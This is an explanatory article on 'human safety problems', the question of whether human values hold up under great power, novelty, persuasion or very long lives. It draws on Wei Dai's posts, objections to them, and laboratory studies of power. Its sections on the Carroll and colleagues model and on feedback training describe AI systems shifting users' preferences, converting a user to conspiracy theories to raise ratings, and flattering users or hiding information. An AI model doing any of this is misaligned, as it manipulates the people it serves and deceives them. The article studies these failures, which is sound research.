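# Human safety problems: whether human values stay sound when people gain power or capability

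## What a human safety problem is

A human safety problem is a way a person's values or judgement can fail under conditions unlike those that formed them. The term comes from research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers worry that a system will behave well in testing but badly in use. Some of them think people have the same weakness, and that it will matter a great deal if technology gives some people far more power, faster minds or much longer lives.

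Suppose a country doctor of fifty, who is honest, patient and good to her neighbours, comes to control an AI system strong enough to overrule any government. Or suppose a treatment lets her think a thousand times faster, or keeps her healthy for a thousand years. Would her values still be worth following? She earned her good record over a few decades, among colleagues who could complain about her and patients who could go elsewhere, on questions that other doctors had mostly faced before. That record is good evidence of how she acts in those conditions, but much weaker evidence of how she would act with so much more power, speed or time.

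### Terms from AI safety

AI alignment, in the broad sense, is the work of making AI systems pursue aims that people would want them to pursue. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrower sense, now usually called intent alignment, in which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. He compared such an AI to a human assistant. An assistant who buys apples in the mistaken belief that the boss prefers them to oranges is still aligned. An aligned AI can also make moral mistakes. Christiano's definition covers getting an AI to try to do the right thing but not working out what is right, a problem he thought much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. Human safety problems mostly belong to the part his definition leaves out.

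Distributional shift is a change in circumstances that takes a learned system outside the range of cases it learned from. Issawiki's short entry *Human safety problem* gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and behaves dangerously in an office. The proposed human counterpart is a person in a situation that nothing has prepared them for or, on a larger scale, humanity in a modern world that differs from the conditions it evolved in.

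An adversarial example is an input found by search that makes a system give a confident wrong answer. It might be a photograph with changes too faint for a person to notice, which an image classifier labels as something quite different. Such a photograph would almost never arise by chance. A person or program has to find it by trying small changes one after another and keeping those that push the classifier towards the mistake.

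Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and which methods of doing it are correct. It is relevant to human safety problems because questions about values are largely philosophical. If a person learns to multiply a thousand times faster, anyone with a calculator can check the answers. Nobody has a comparable check for a person who does moral philosophy a thousand times faster, so it is unclear what would count as improving that person's mind.

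### How the problem got its name

In December 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, described the problem in two short posts on LessWrong, a discussion site that many AI safety researchers use.

*Three AI Safety Related Ideas* starts from the claim that many AI safety problems probably have counterparts in people. Dai wrote that designers should not begin by assuming that humans are safe and then try to show, step by step, that the increasingly powerful systems those humans train are also safe. Designers should also ask whether one design would worsen human weaknesses more than another. He also saw an opportunity for AI to help, either by taking over some power from unsafe people or by strengthening the safeguards people already have, such as reflection, in which a person examines and revises their values through argument, experience and discussion.

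The same post also proposes having AI answer ultimately to idealised humans, meaning hypothetical versions of people who can reflect in safe conditions with enough time and information. They might be uploaded minds, which are working copies of human brains that run on a computer. The post also warns that some approaches to alignment will speed up certain kinds of intellectual work more than others, roughly those where a good answer is easy to recognise. If philosophy is not among them, an AI that serves its users faithfully could still give them new powers faster than it helps them learn what to do with those powers.

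*Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* assumes that AI systems are aligned and describes how they could still damage their users' values, sometimes by accident. AI could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in situations so new, that their moral development cannot keep up. It could invent pleasures far more compelling than today's video games and social media. Even an honest attempt to find out what a person most wants might amount to a search for adversarial examples, because it would favour whatever draws the strongest response.

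The post's other problem is deliberate attack. In a world of many AI systems with different owners, each owner has a reason to use AI to manipulate other people's values. Dai thought attack was easier than defense because an attacker can check whether the target has started to behave as intended, and machines learn well when success can be measured. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and no one has a test for that. Cutting off all outside contact would block manipulation but also end the conversations through which people's values improve.

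Dai wondered in the comments why he seemed to be the first to publicise such an obvious parallel. One reader replied that people had already discussed most of these worries under headings such as misuse and superstimuli, but mostly not as machine-learning failures in humans. The reader thought it would be productive to go through the known machine-learning failures one by one and look for the human version of each.

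A month or so later, the AI researcher Richard Ngo listed the human safety problem among six arguments for prioritizing AI safety. He wrote that we could not give anyone absolute power and be confident that the long-term future would turn out well. He was less interested in the familiar point that power corrupts than in the limits of treating people as mostly rational agents who pursue their values. That view makes sense in everyday life but breaks down in extreme cases, which suggests that the values were never fully coherent. He also doubted that handing the decision to a group would help much, since no known institution looks reliable over thousands of years. Ngo later added that he no longer thinks of this as an AI safety problem, which leaves open whether the problem is real.

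Dai still includes the problem in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), his catalogue of AI risks that he thinks too few people understand, as an entry headed "Power corrupts (or reveals)". The words "or reveals" matter because, if power only reveals what a person was already like, their values need not have changed, and someone watching for change would miss the danger.

### Four routes to failure

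The failures that these writers describe come about through power, novelty, persuasion or sheer length of time.

The oldest worry is about power, because part of what keeps people decent may be that others can hit back. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human society works because many people of similar power influence and depend on one another, and that a great concentration of power could remove that pressure. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few?* (2026), a debate with Seth Herd, the pseudonymous writer cousin_it points out that King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. The example is useful because it holds the man constant, although race, distance and money differed between the two cases as well as power. Herd expects power that nobody can take away to make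 most people kinder, because he thinks a ruler without rivals has nothing to fear and most people are kind when they feel safe. He still puts the chance of a truly horrible person being in control at 1 to 10 per cent.

Dai illustrated the problem of novelty with a puzzle. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. May the player switch it off? Does it help to save the game first, with no plan to resume it? What if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game? Few people have a settled intuition about this, and those who do have little reason to trust it, because no experience with a similar case has ever corrected it. Refusing to switch anything off isn't obviously safe either, because it could tie up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

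Persuasion can lead people astray even when no one intends harm. Suppose someone asks an AI adviser about a moral question, and the adviser, trying to help, searches through thousands of arguments for the one that person will find most convincing. A wide enough search will turn up arguments that are convincing but wrong. Recommender systems, which pick what people watch and read, pose a milder form of the problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes formal research showing how such a system can gain an incentive to shift its users' preferences towards ones it can satisfy more easily.

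Values can go wrong over a long enough time without any single bad event. Ngo gave the example of running his own brain for a billion years, after which he thought his values would very likely have shifted in ways his original self would not endorse. A thousand years might be enough. The doctor could change a little each decade, approve of every change when she made it, and at nine hundred still have values that might have appalled her at fifty.

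### Drift, corruption and growth

Being appalled by someone's values does not settle who is right. Value drift is any change in what a person values over time, for better or worse. Value corruption is drift that makes the person's values worse by some stated standard. Legitimate moral growth is change that neither the person nor anyone else has good reason to regret. If a man thinks at twenty that animal suffering counts for nothing, and at fifty that it counts for a lot, his values have drifted. Whether that drift is growth or corruption depends on the standard, and there are three main candidates.

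The simplest test is whether a person's earlier self would approve of the change in their values, and we can at least find that out by asking people beforehand. But this is far too strict, because by that standard a slave owner who comes to oppose slavery has become corrupt.

A second candidate is what the person would endorse after careful reflection, free from manipulation and with enough time and information. This standard allows for growth but still rules out brainwashing. However, nobody has observed such reflection, and the same person might reach different conclusions from different starting points or if the arguments came in a different order. Reflection can also go badly wrong on its own. One of Dai's readers gave the example of a grand social theory that implies a whole class of people must die. In that case, a gut feeling that killing is wrong is a better guide than the theory.

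The remaining candidate is an objective moral truth. If there is one, corruption is movement away from it, whatever the person thinks before or after. But philosophers disagree about whether it exists, and those who believe in it disagree about what it is, so we cannot currently use it to judge whether a particular change in someone's values is corruption.

Some writers try to avoid the difficulty by judging how a change in values came about rather than where it ended. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that values are malleable, that some changes to them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor block legitimate ones. In an example that goes with this argument, a man suspects that he is missing something in jazz, goes to concerts for several weeks and comes to love the music. A woman comes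 to love it because a cult that venerates jazz has used drugs and coercive techniques on her. There is nothing wrong with loving jazz, but only the man could have stopped the process at any point. The test is attractive because it requires no view about which values are correct, but for the same reason it can pass a bad outcome that somebody reached freely.

The distinction already affects how AI developers should use human feedback. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) studied people whose moral judgements, given as feedback to an AI, changed over time. The changes seemed to have different causes in different participants, and some may have been authentic updates in moral reasoning. A developer needs to know why people changed to decide whether to give their later judgements more weight, as better considered, or to smooth out the changes as random.

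Ngo used a looser standard, "broadly acceptable values", because he could not say how much change was all right. He was more certain about clear failures, such as caring about very few beings or wanting one's enemies to suffer as much as possible. We can say much about corruption using only such cases.

### Why it matters

An AI that does what people want will reproduce any flaws in what they want. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) makes this point about artificial general intelligence, which it takes to be powerful enough to dominate humanity. If such a system is fully aligned with people whose goals are thoughtless or malicious, it will pursue bad outcomes very effectively. The paper adds that plausibly no human can be trusted with that much power. Tom Davidson argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that people fall far short of their own moral standards, while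 current AI models are nicer, more patient and more honest, so a future AI might live up to human standards better than a randomly chosen human. He presents this as a rough note, and it assumes that the good behavior of today's models will carry over to systems with real power. The human safety problem calls into question a similar assumption about people, that their good behavior will last once they gain power.

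*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues against building AI around the aggregate of people's actual preferences, because evolution and early culture shaped human values for survival in small groups, not for running large technological societies. It proposes aiming instead at what people aspire to on reflection, an approach that depends on that reflection going well.

Plans to improve humans themselves face the same problem. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) argues that human intelligence amplification, making people much smarter by biological or other means, would lower the risk of a catastrophe from AI. Its author acknowledges that value drift is a problem for these methods and wrote a companion piece, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, on how amplification might instead raise the risk. In the discussion under *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, one participant hoped to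 put off the hardest questions about AI until humans are much smarter on average and understand philosophical reasoning better. Both ideas assume that people's values stay good as they become smarter. The second also assumes that smarter people do better philosophy, which is hard to confirm without agreement on what better philosophy is.

### Kinds of evidence

How often real people fail in these ways is partly an empirical question, and Dai has asked for research on how serious the problem is. This is hard to study because no one has ever held absolute power with no prospect of losing it, or lived for a thousand years. Herd argues that because past rulers had rivals to fear, their cruelty may be weak evidence of how a ruler without rivals would behave.

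Theoretical arguments can show under what conditions values would fail, but not how common such failures are. Laboratory experiments can isolate cause and effect by giving volunteers a little power at random, but an hour's authority over a stranger is very different from ruling a country. Field data on officeholders and the newly rich involve real stakes, but people who win office differ from those who don't. Natural experiments, in which a real event such as a lottery assigns people to different conditions almost at random, can remove this difference.

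Surveys that follow the same people for decades show how much values shift and at what ages, but they cover only ordinary lives. Clinical cases in which injury, illness or drugs have altered someone's brain can show that character or intelligence can change without the other, though a damaged brain is a poor model of an improved one. Persuasion studies measure how far a message or a chatbot moves opinion, but it is much harder to establish whether it moved people for bad reasons. Research on philosophical judgement can test whether experts' answers stay the same when someone rewords a question or changes the order, but not which of those answers are true.

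## Theoretical arguments that human values fail outside familiar conditions

The main theoretical argument starts from distributional shift. A system that learns from examples picks up rules that fit those examples, but its training doesn't ensure that the rules are correct elsewhere. Human valuing is also learned, in a loose sense. Evolution shaped our emotions over many generations of life in small groups, and parents, teachers and neighbours then shape each person's opinions over a couple of decades. All of this happens within a narrow range of situations, so a person's values may lead to sensible judgments inside that range but nearly random ones outside it.

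According to *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples fool image classifiers because the classifiers rely on features that predict the right label in ordinary photographs but that tiny changes to the pixels can alter. A faint pattern that no person would notice may help a classifier tell cats from dogs as much as the shape of the ears does. On this view, the classifier fails because somebody has tampered with a cue that normally works, not because it has a bug. People may judge by similar cues, such as a calm voice and a steady gaze, which are fair signs of honesty among neighbours but which a practised fraudster can fake.

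### The creatures in the game

Dai's puzzle about seemingly sentient creatures in a computer game shows how human values might fail to give an answer. He asks whether it is all right to switch the game off if the player has saved it, if other copies exist, or if the player cannot save it but could recreate the creatures from the starting number that generated them. He also asks what the player owes the creatures in general, for example whether there is a duty to give them happier lives than they would otherwise have had.

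Dai's questions are hard because they separate features of killing that usually occur together. In ordinary life, killing someone ends their experiences, destroys a unique person, wrecks their plans and cannot be undone, so nobody growing up has to learn which of these makes it wrong. In Dai's questions, a saved game makes the shutdown reversible, and the other copies mean that nothing unique is lost. Someone could have excellent judgement in every case they had ever met and still have no answer, because many different moral rules agree about those cases.

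One reader answered with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's principle against irreversibly destroying unique knowledge and perspectives. Under this principle, the player may shut the game down only after saving it, and only if there is some chance of resuming it later. Identical copies can be deleted when the resources are needed for something else, though probably not for fun.

Dai replied with a new case in which two sealed computers hold one creature each, and one creature can earn a small reward by pressing a button that blows up the other computer. Aaronson had argued for protecting a mind because its loss deprives everyone else of something irreplaceable. The creature with the button never had access to the other's knowledge, so it loses nothing, and the principle seems to permit the killing. Dai thought the creatures' experiences ought to count, so shutting down the game might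 be right if their lives would contain more bad than good, though he said he was really unsure. The reader objected that the principle was only meant to make sense in a variety of real-life situations. This is more or less what the argument predicts, that human values fail outside familiar conditions. On the other hand, Dai found the flaw just by thinking about it.

He later suggested that the failure might come before values are involved. People evaluate a mental model of the world rather than the world itself, and in a strange enough situation they may be unable to build that model. He thought many ineffective charities might exploit a milder version of this weakness by appealing to the part of the mind that estimates how much good a donation does.

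### How small the safe region might be

Dai went further than the argument above. He had once thought of human failures as like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases. The comparison with machine learning persuaded him that people probably behave sensibly only in "a small, hard to define region" of possible inputs, surrounded by a lot of bad behaviour.

If failures are rare bugs, people who gain new powers can mostly carry on and deal with problems as they come up. But if the safe region is small and nobody knows where it ends, almost any large change in a person's circumstances could take them out of it without warning.

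The argument gives better support to the modest view that human values are untested outside familiar conditions than to the claim that they mostly fail there. If values formed in a narrow range of situations, we have little evidence that they work elsewhere, but it does not follow that they fail. To show that they mostly fail, we would need to know how human values generalise, and machine learning is an unreliable guide to that, since learned systems often cope with cases they have never seen. The claim is also hard to test because the range of familiar situations is vaguely defined. When someone behaves well in a new situation, a defender of the claim can always say that the person was still within that range.

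### Why search makes errors worse

Occasional errors of judgement might do little harm if people met new situations at random. But people with more power choose from more options, and an AI can search through far more of them than any person could. The search selects the option rated highest, which may rank there because it is good or because it has been overrated.

Suppose someone is choosing among 1,000 options whose true values average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The person's estimate of each option, its score, is the true value plus an error that also averages zero and is unrelated to the true value. Both are normally distributed. The highest of the 1,000 scores will on average be about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If the errors have a standard deviation of *s*, the scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + *s*²), and on average a share 1/(1 + *s*²) of the winning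 option's score comes from its true value.

Suppose *s* is 1 in familiar conditions and 3 in unfamiliar ones. In familiar conditions, the winner scores about 4.6. Half of that is real, so its expected true value is about 2.3. In unfamiliar conditions, the winner looks more than twice as good to the person, with a score of about 10.2, but only a tenth of that is real. Its expected true value falls by more than half, to about 1.0, and the remaining 9.2 is expected error.

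Search also draws people towards unfamiliar options. If only ten of the 1,000 options are unfamiliar and the error sizes are the same as before, people will choose one of those ten a little more than half the time.

Search still helps in this example. An option picked at random would have an expected value of zero, and widening the search to a million options at the higher error level would raise the winner's true value from 1.0 to about 1.5. When errors follow a bell curve, search yields less value than estimated but does no harm.

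Searching more options can do harm when a few errors are enormous. In a version of the example with the smaller error level, one option in a thousand scores 20 whatever its true value, and these misscored options are worth nothing on average. The expected true value of the highest-scoring option is about 1.1 in a search of ten options and 1.6 in a search of a hundred. It falls to about 0.8 with a thousand options and to practically zero with ten thousand, because a search that large almost certainly finds a misscored option. If the misscored options are worse than nothing, as a very addictive product might be, choosing at random would be better than searching ten thousand options.

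Whether human judgement contains errors like these is an empirical question, though *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) reported that adversarial images made for machines also affect people. The illustration does show that a good record is limited reassurance, because a person who has made a few hundred choices may never have met an option that a search through ten thousand would always find.

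### When the AI can change the judge

In the illustration, the person's way of judging stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an AI can change it too.

Carroll and colleagues began with the standard model of an AI acting over time, the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, the world moves to a new state and a reward function gives the step a score. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. They added the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects their judgments. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ. The same person can therefore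 give the same event different scores at different times. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach.

The main example is Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Before he believes the theories, Bob never wants to see them, even if he were to become a believer. Once he believes them, he always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing. The first exposure scores −100 because the original Bob rates it, and each later exposure scores +100 because the converted Bob rates it. The total is zero over two steps and +100 over three. So an AI that maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, and plans at least three steps ahead, will convert him and keep him converted.

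Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that someone might give such an AI.

| Objective | Judgement the AI tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It pays to turn people into someone easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to the whole period | Earlier objections count for nothing, so any influence that ends in approval can pay |
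| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It locks in old values, and can still change the person and leave them unhappy |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help people improve beyond that course, and influence can still pay |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave the course of their values unchanged | Doing nothing is often the only permitted policy |
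| Myopic reward | The person's at this moment, with no planning ahead | Quick influence can still pay, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | A single standard chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could reach | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

Several of these types of reward resemble existing practices or proposals. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time are close to real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it. A model can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. *Position* proposes holding AI to a fixed minimum standard of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which is similar in spirit to a privileged reward.

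An AI that optimizes a person's initial reward can have reason to change that person's values, even though it ignores any such change when it scores outcomes. An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. His AI can motivate him to become one, but once he is a poet he hates it. An AI that optimizes his initial reward will make him a poet and keep him one, although his later self would score every step at −10. Similarly, an AI that learned Bob's wishes after his conversion would pull him back whenever he drifted away from conspiracy theories. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, raises a similar worry that misaligned agents could reinforce outdated values.

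ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a policy only if every version of the person that could come about would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without becoming worse for another. This permits influence that every version would welcome, which might include good teaching. But the two Bobs disagree completely, so ParetoUD doesn't allow the AI to do anything for him.

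Changing how far ahead the AI plans does not solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out slow kinds of influence and leaves less time for influence to increase reward, but it also leaves out long-term harms. Clickbait, for example, gets attention now and loses trust later, and avoiding it was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But long horizons can encourage influence. The paper proves this for a simple class of cases where a person can change only once and cannot change back. If the changed person would give even slightly higher average ratings in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, an AI that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always cause the change.

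The problem in these results arises because Bob's values can be changed and the AI gains by changing them. Bob knows exactly what he wants before and after his conversion, so the results do not depend on values becoming random in strange conditions. Someone who rejects the comparison between people and image classifiers therefore still has to deal with this problem.

Carroll and colleagues used deliberately simple examples and chose the numbers in them, so the examples prove that each objective can fail, but not that it often does. The model also assumes that the AI knows exactly how the person would judge everything in every state. They argue that this strengthens the conclusion, since the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge of what people want. They also point out that the same numbers could describe desirable influence. For example, the AI might get Bob to take up exercise,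 which he dreads at first and comes to love. The mathematics would be identical, so distinguishing growth from corruption requires a separate judgement about which changes are legitimate.

The paper is still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage, without any theory, to help friends whose wishes change. Researchers have been slow to build that skill into their methods. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), the main approaches to learning human preferences still assume a single objective whose authority never changes.

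### Whether people can notice their own errors

Readers of Dai's posts raised several objections, the most detailed from Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2019 (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Rohin Shah*). Shah thought the analogy was weaker than it seems because people can reason explicitly and have some idea of what they know, so they should be able to detect adversarial examples. He expected quick intuitions about value to be "horribly wrong" outside current environments, but was not sure the same was true of explicit reasoning. Image classifiers fail on pictures very close to the ones they learned from, whereas human reasoning has worked well in environments far from those it evolved in.

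Research on how people learn lends the objection some support. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Go program that faced the champion Lee Sedol had played over 100 million matches, while he could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. It also discusses evidence that people can learn a new handwritten character from a single example. If people learn so much more from each example, they may also generalize further beyond familiar conditions than a classifier does.

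Dai accepted part of this. He thought explicit reasoning might eventually reach correct judgements, given enough time and discussion with friendly people, but that it is often wrong in the short and medium run and that perhaps only a few people are good enough at it to get there. Whether errors of value shrink with time depends partly on how real people change over their lives. Dai also expected some wrong arguments to be extremely persuasive, which would make them adversarial examples for reasoning itself, and Shah agreed that such arguments probably exist.

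The successes of explicit reasoning are also less reassuring about values than they seem, because many of them come from fields such as engineering and medicine, where mistakes eventually become obvious, as when a bridge falls down. Moral reasoning gets much less correction of this kind. Shah himself brought up the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it and quickly changed his mind. Hitchens must already have known that it was very unpleasant, but that knowledge had not changed his view.

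In reply to Shah, Dai proposed that intuition and explicit reasoning protect people by checking each other. When they disagree, we feel confused, which serves as a warning. This would explain why people can be right to let a gut feeling stop them from acting on a monstrous theory, or to let an argument overturn a prejudice. But Dai thought the check could fail if intuition and reasoning are wrong in the same direction, as often happens when we want something to be true, or if we feel so sure of one that we override the other. Even when the warning works, it is unclear what people who are confused about their own values should do next.

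Checking reasoning against intuition helps only to the extent that the two err independently. If each misses one bad argument in ten, one in a hundred gets past both when their errors are independent, but one in ten does when they always make the same mistakes. Psychologists have found reasons to doubt that the two are very independent. The Psychologist reported on four experiments in which Bence Bago and Wim De Neys gave logical puzzles to hundreds of people. Participants rarely overruled their intuition after deliberating, and those who got the right answer more often did so by intuition alone. *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking* criticises the common assumption that some answers can come only from deliberation. These findings concern logic, so they are only indirect evidence about values, but they suggest that when a person's intuition agrees with their reasoning, the agreement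 may add little support.

Image classifiers have a similar difficulty. An adversarial example made for one classifier often fools others too, and Shah said in the discussion that combining several classifiers mostly doesn't help. Dai thought the human check was probably good enough to stop other people much of the time, though he thought it had failed against Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults. He doubted it would hold against a much more powerful search. His doubt seems reasonable, because a search that keeps whatever convinces a person will end up keeping arguments that get past both checks.

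### Whether the analogy adds anything

Another commenter, a researcher who worked on intent alignment, agreed that some inputs make people behave in ways they would not endorse on reflection. He also thought that deliberating correctly is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he asked what the analogy to security flaws in machine learning adds, since the details of the problem and the available remedies seemed to him quite different.

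Dai answered that the safe region is small, which he said called for much greater distrust of people and a higher estimate of how hard the problem is. That claim is the least well supported part of his case, so the objection has some force. The analogy is more useful for identifying what to check, such as whether a person's record comes from conditions like the new ones and whether a search selected the options in front of them. The general observation that people sometimes behave badly does not suggest either check.

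### Whether values can be wrong by their own lights

A classifier that labels a picture of a cat as a toaster is wrong because the picture shows a cat. One reader asked what could make someone's values wrong in the same way, if those values are themselves the standard. He also doubted that values produce random judgments in very unfamiliar situations. He expected to be indifferent between two outcomes he couldn't understand. If an argument then led him to prefer one, he thought it would probably have changed his beliefs about the outcomes rather than his values.

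Dai admitted that he had no formal answer, but his intuition was that some values are more arbitrary than others. A value that someone learned as a child about familiar situations, or one with a deep philosophical justification, seems less arbitrary than one that exists because a cosmic ray hit a neuron. He thought that people's answers in alien situations are more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. He hoped that philosophical reasoning could find a right way to extend the less arbitrary values to new cases, which depends on people being able to tell good philosophy from bad.

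A simpler reply is that people can be wrong about what their own values imply. Sophie Bridgers distinguishes what makes something a human value from how accurately people report their values. Under time pressure, or with the wrong incentives or background, people can misjudge both which values they hold and what those values mean for a decision. They are then wrong by their own standards, so calling them wrong doesn't require an objective morality. This reply covers many of the cases that worry Dai, including addiction and persuasive bad arguments, but not someone who has thought the matter through, knows the facts and still holds values that others find appalling.

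The same reader suggested that if people dislike having their values corrupted, an aligned AI will share that dislike and, being much smarter than they are, will find ways to avoid corrupting them. Dai replied that some users will not care about the danger, and that their AIs may not care either. Even an AI that does care may face choices that it cannot settle alone and cannot ask its user about without influencing the answer. A very cautious AI would then be unable to act, and a bolder one might corrupt its user despite trying hard not to. Carroll and colleagues later found much the same trade-off in their model.

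### Whether the problem is either harmless or hopeless

Another objection is a dilemma about whether we can tell when our values fail. If they fail in some situations and we can never tell, nobody can solve the problem, because solving it would require identifying those situations. If we can identify them, as we do when we recognise that social media is addictive, then our complete values were sound all along, and an AI that models us accurately will be as immune as we are.

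This argument overlooks that the harm also depends on when people notice the failure and what they can do about it. Fraud victims often see through the fraud the next day. Many gamblers know they are addicted and still lose their savings. People can also reduce the harm without identifying every bad case in advance. A gambler whose sister holds the bank card is still vulnerable to casinos but loses much less money. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar argument about machines. It considers the possibility that even superintelligent systems will never be fully robust to adversarial attack, and favours alignment methods that still work when some of their parts can be fooled.

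## Laboratory experiments on power and selfish behaviour

Bad behaviour by people with power has three common explanations. Power may have changed them, so that they now want or tolerate things they would once have rejected. Power may have revealed what they were already like, because they no longer need to hide it. Or power may have attracted people already inclined to abuse it.

The precautions we need depend on which explanation is right. If power only reveals character, we can look for people of good character and put them in charge. If it attracts the wrong people, we can choose leaders who never asked for the job, perhaps by lot. If power changes people, neither precaution would be enough, because good people would not stay good. More than one explanation may be true. In their review *Interpersonal Power*, Sturm and Antonakis (2015) concluded that power can profoundly change the people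 who hold it and also frees them to express themselves.

Most experiments don't measure attraction to power, because the experimenter assigns power at random and nobody can seek it. *Allure of Power* (2025) is an exception. Its participants play in pairs and can spend money on power over the outcome, so researchers can measure who pays most for power and how often people buy power they never use.

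### Why power might corrupt

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) presents the most influential psychological theory of power. Powerful people have more rewards within reach and fewer people who can punish them. According to the theory, this improves their mood, draws their attention to what they could gain and makes them quicker to act on impulse. People with little power face more threats, so they watch for danger and hold back.

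On this theory, power mainly makes people less inhibited. The effect depends on what they were holding back, which could be greed or a shy person's wish to help. *From power to action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) found that people who had been thinking about power were more likely to act in a social dilemma, a situation where private and common interests conflict, whether the action helped the others or hurt them. The theory therefore fits the idea that power reveals character at least as well as the idea that power changes it.

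Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed an evolutionary explanation in 2008. He supposed that, among our ancestors, men who used power to take more wives and more of the meat left more children. Nobody would have supported a man who announced this plan, and it would have been hard to hide because people are not perfect liars. Evolution would then have favoured people who sincerely believed that the current chief was corrupt and that they would rule for everyone's good, but who were tempted to abuse power once they had it. They would not have been lying, because they would have had no plan to abuse power, even an unconscious one.

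If this is right, people's sincerity is poor evidence of how they will rule, even to themselves. But the account is speculative. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be fairly equal and to stop anyone from rising far above the rest, so our ancestors may have had few chances to abuse power. A simpler explanation is that people, like many animals, test limits and carry on when nothing bad happens. Yudkowsky himself thought that people could resist the temptation.

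### Simulated managers

In 1972, the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers in a simulated job. Half could give raises, cut pay or transfer people, while the other half could only use persuasion. MacLellan (2013) summarises the results in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*. The managers with formal powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 16 per cent of them. They also rated their workers lower than the other managers did, and the more often they tried to influence a worker, the less they valued that worker. Only 35 per cent wanted to meet the worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79 per cent of the managers without formal powers.

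This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The managers without formal powers used persuasion every time because they had nothing else to use. Each group had 14 people, and about 5 in one group were willing to meet the worker, compared with 11 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

MacLellan searched for a published replication of Kipnis's experiment and asked specialists in the field, but found none. He then ran a pilot in which managers used their formal powers in only about one attempt in sixteen. The pilot included only 28 attempts, too few to show whether Kipnis was wrong or management norms have changed.

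### Leaders who could pay themselves

In the first experiment of *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) randomly chose 162 of 478 students at a Swiss business school to be leaders. Each leader decided once, anonymously, how much real money to pay themselves and their followers, who sat in the same room but had no say.

By default, a leader with one follower received 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or take an extra 50 points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points and cost their followers 180 in total. Some had three followers instead of one. Bendahan and colleagues counted either of the selfish options as corrupt, since both left the group as a whole worse off. Their statistical model gave these estimates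 of how often leaders chose one:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Power roughly doubled the rate of selfish choices. The experimenters assigned power at random, which rules out the explanation that selfish people had sought it.

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the students said what a responsible leader should choose, and only about 3 per cent named the selfish option. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages. All began with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 of them gained two more followers, and in the third, those 72 also gained the very selfish option.

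Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47 per cent of those with low power never chose selfishly in the last two stages, compared with 19 per cent of those with high power. This partly supports Yudkowsky's suspicion of sincere promises, although the students had said what a leader should do, not what they would do themselves. More than half of these low-power leaders also chose selfishly at least once, which shows how little power was necessary.

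### Whether the leaders changed

Bendahan and colleagues explain their results with a model in which a leader's satisfaction is

*U* = *L* + *lx* − *c*(*p*) · max(*x* − *n*, 0).

Here *L* is the leader's starting pay, *x* is how far the leader pushes the split in their own favour, and *l* is what they gain from each unit of *x*. The social norm permits *x* up to *n*. Each unit beyond *n* causes the leader discomfort, *c*(*p*), which the model assumes falls as power, *p*, rises. A leader breaks the norm when *l* is greater than *c*(*p*), so in this model power leads people to break the norm by reducing their discomfort.

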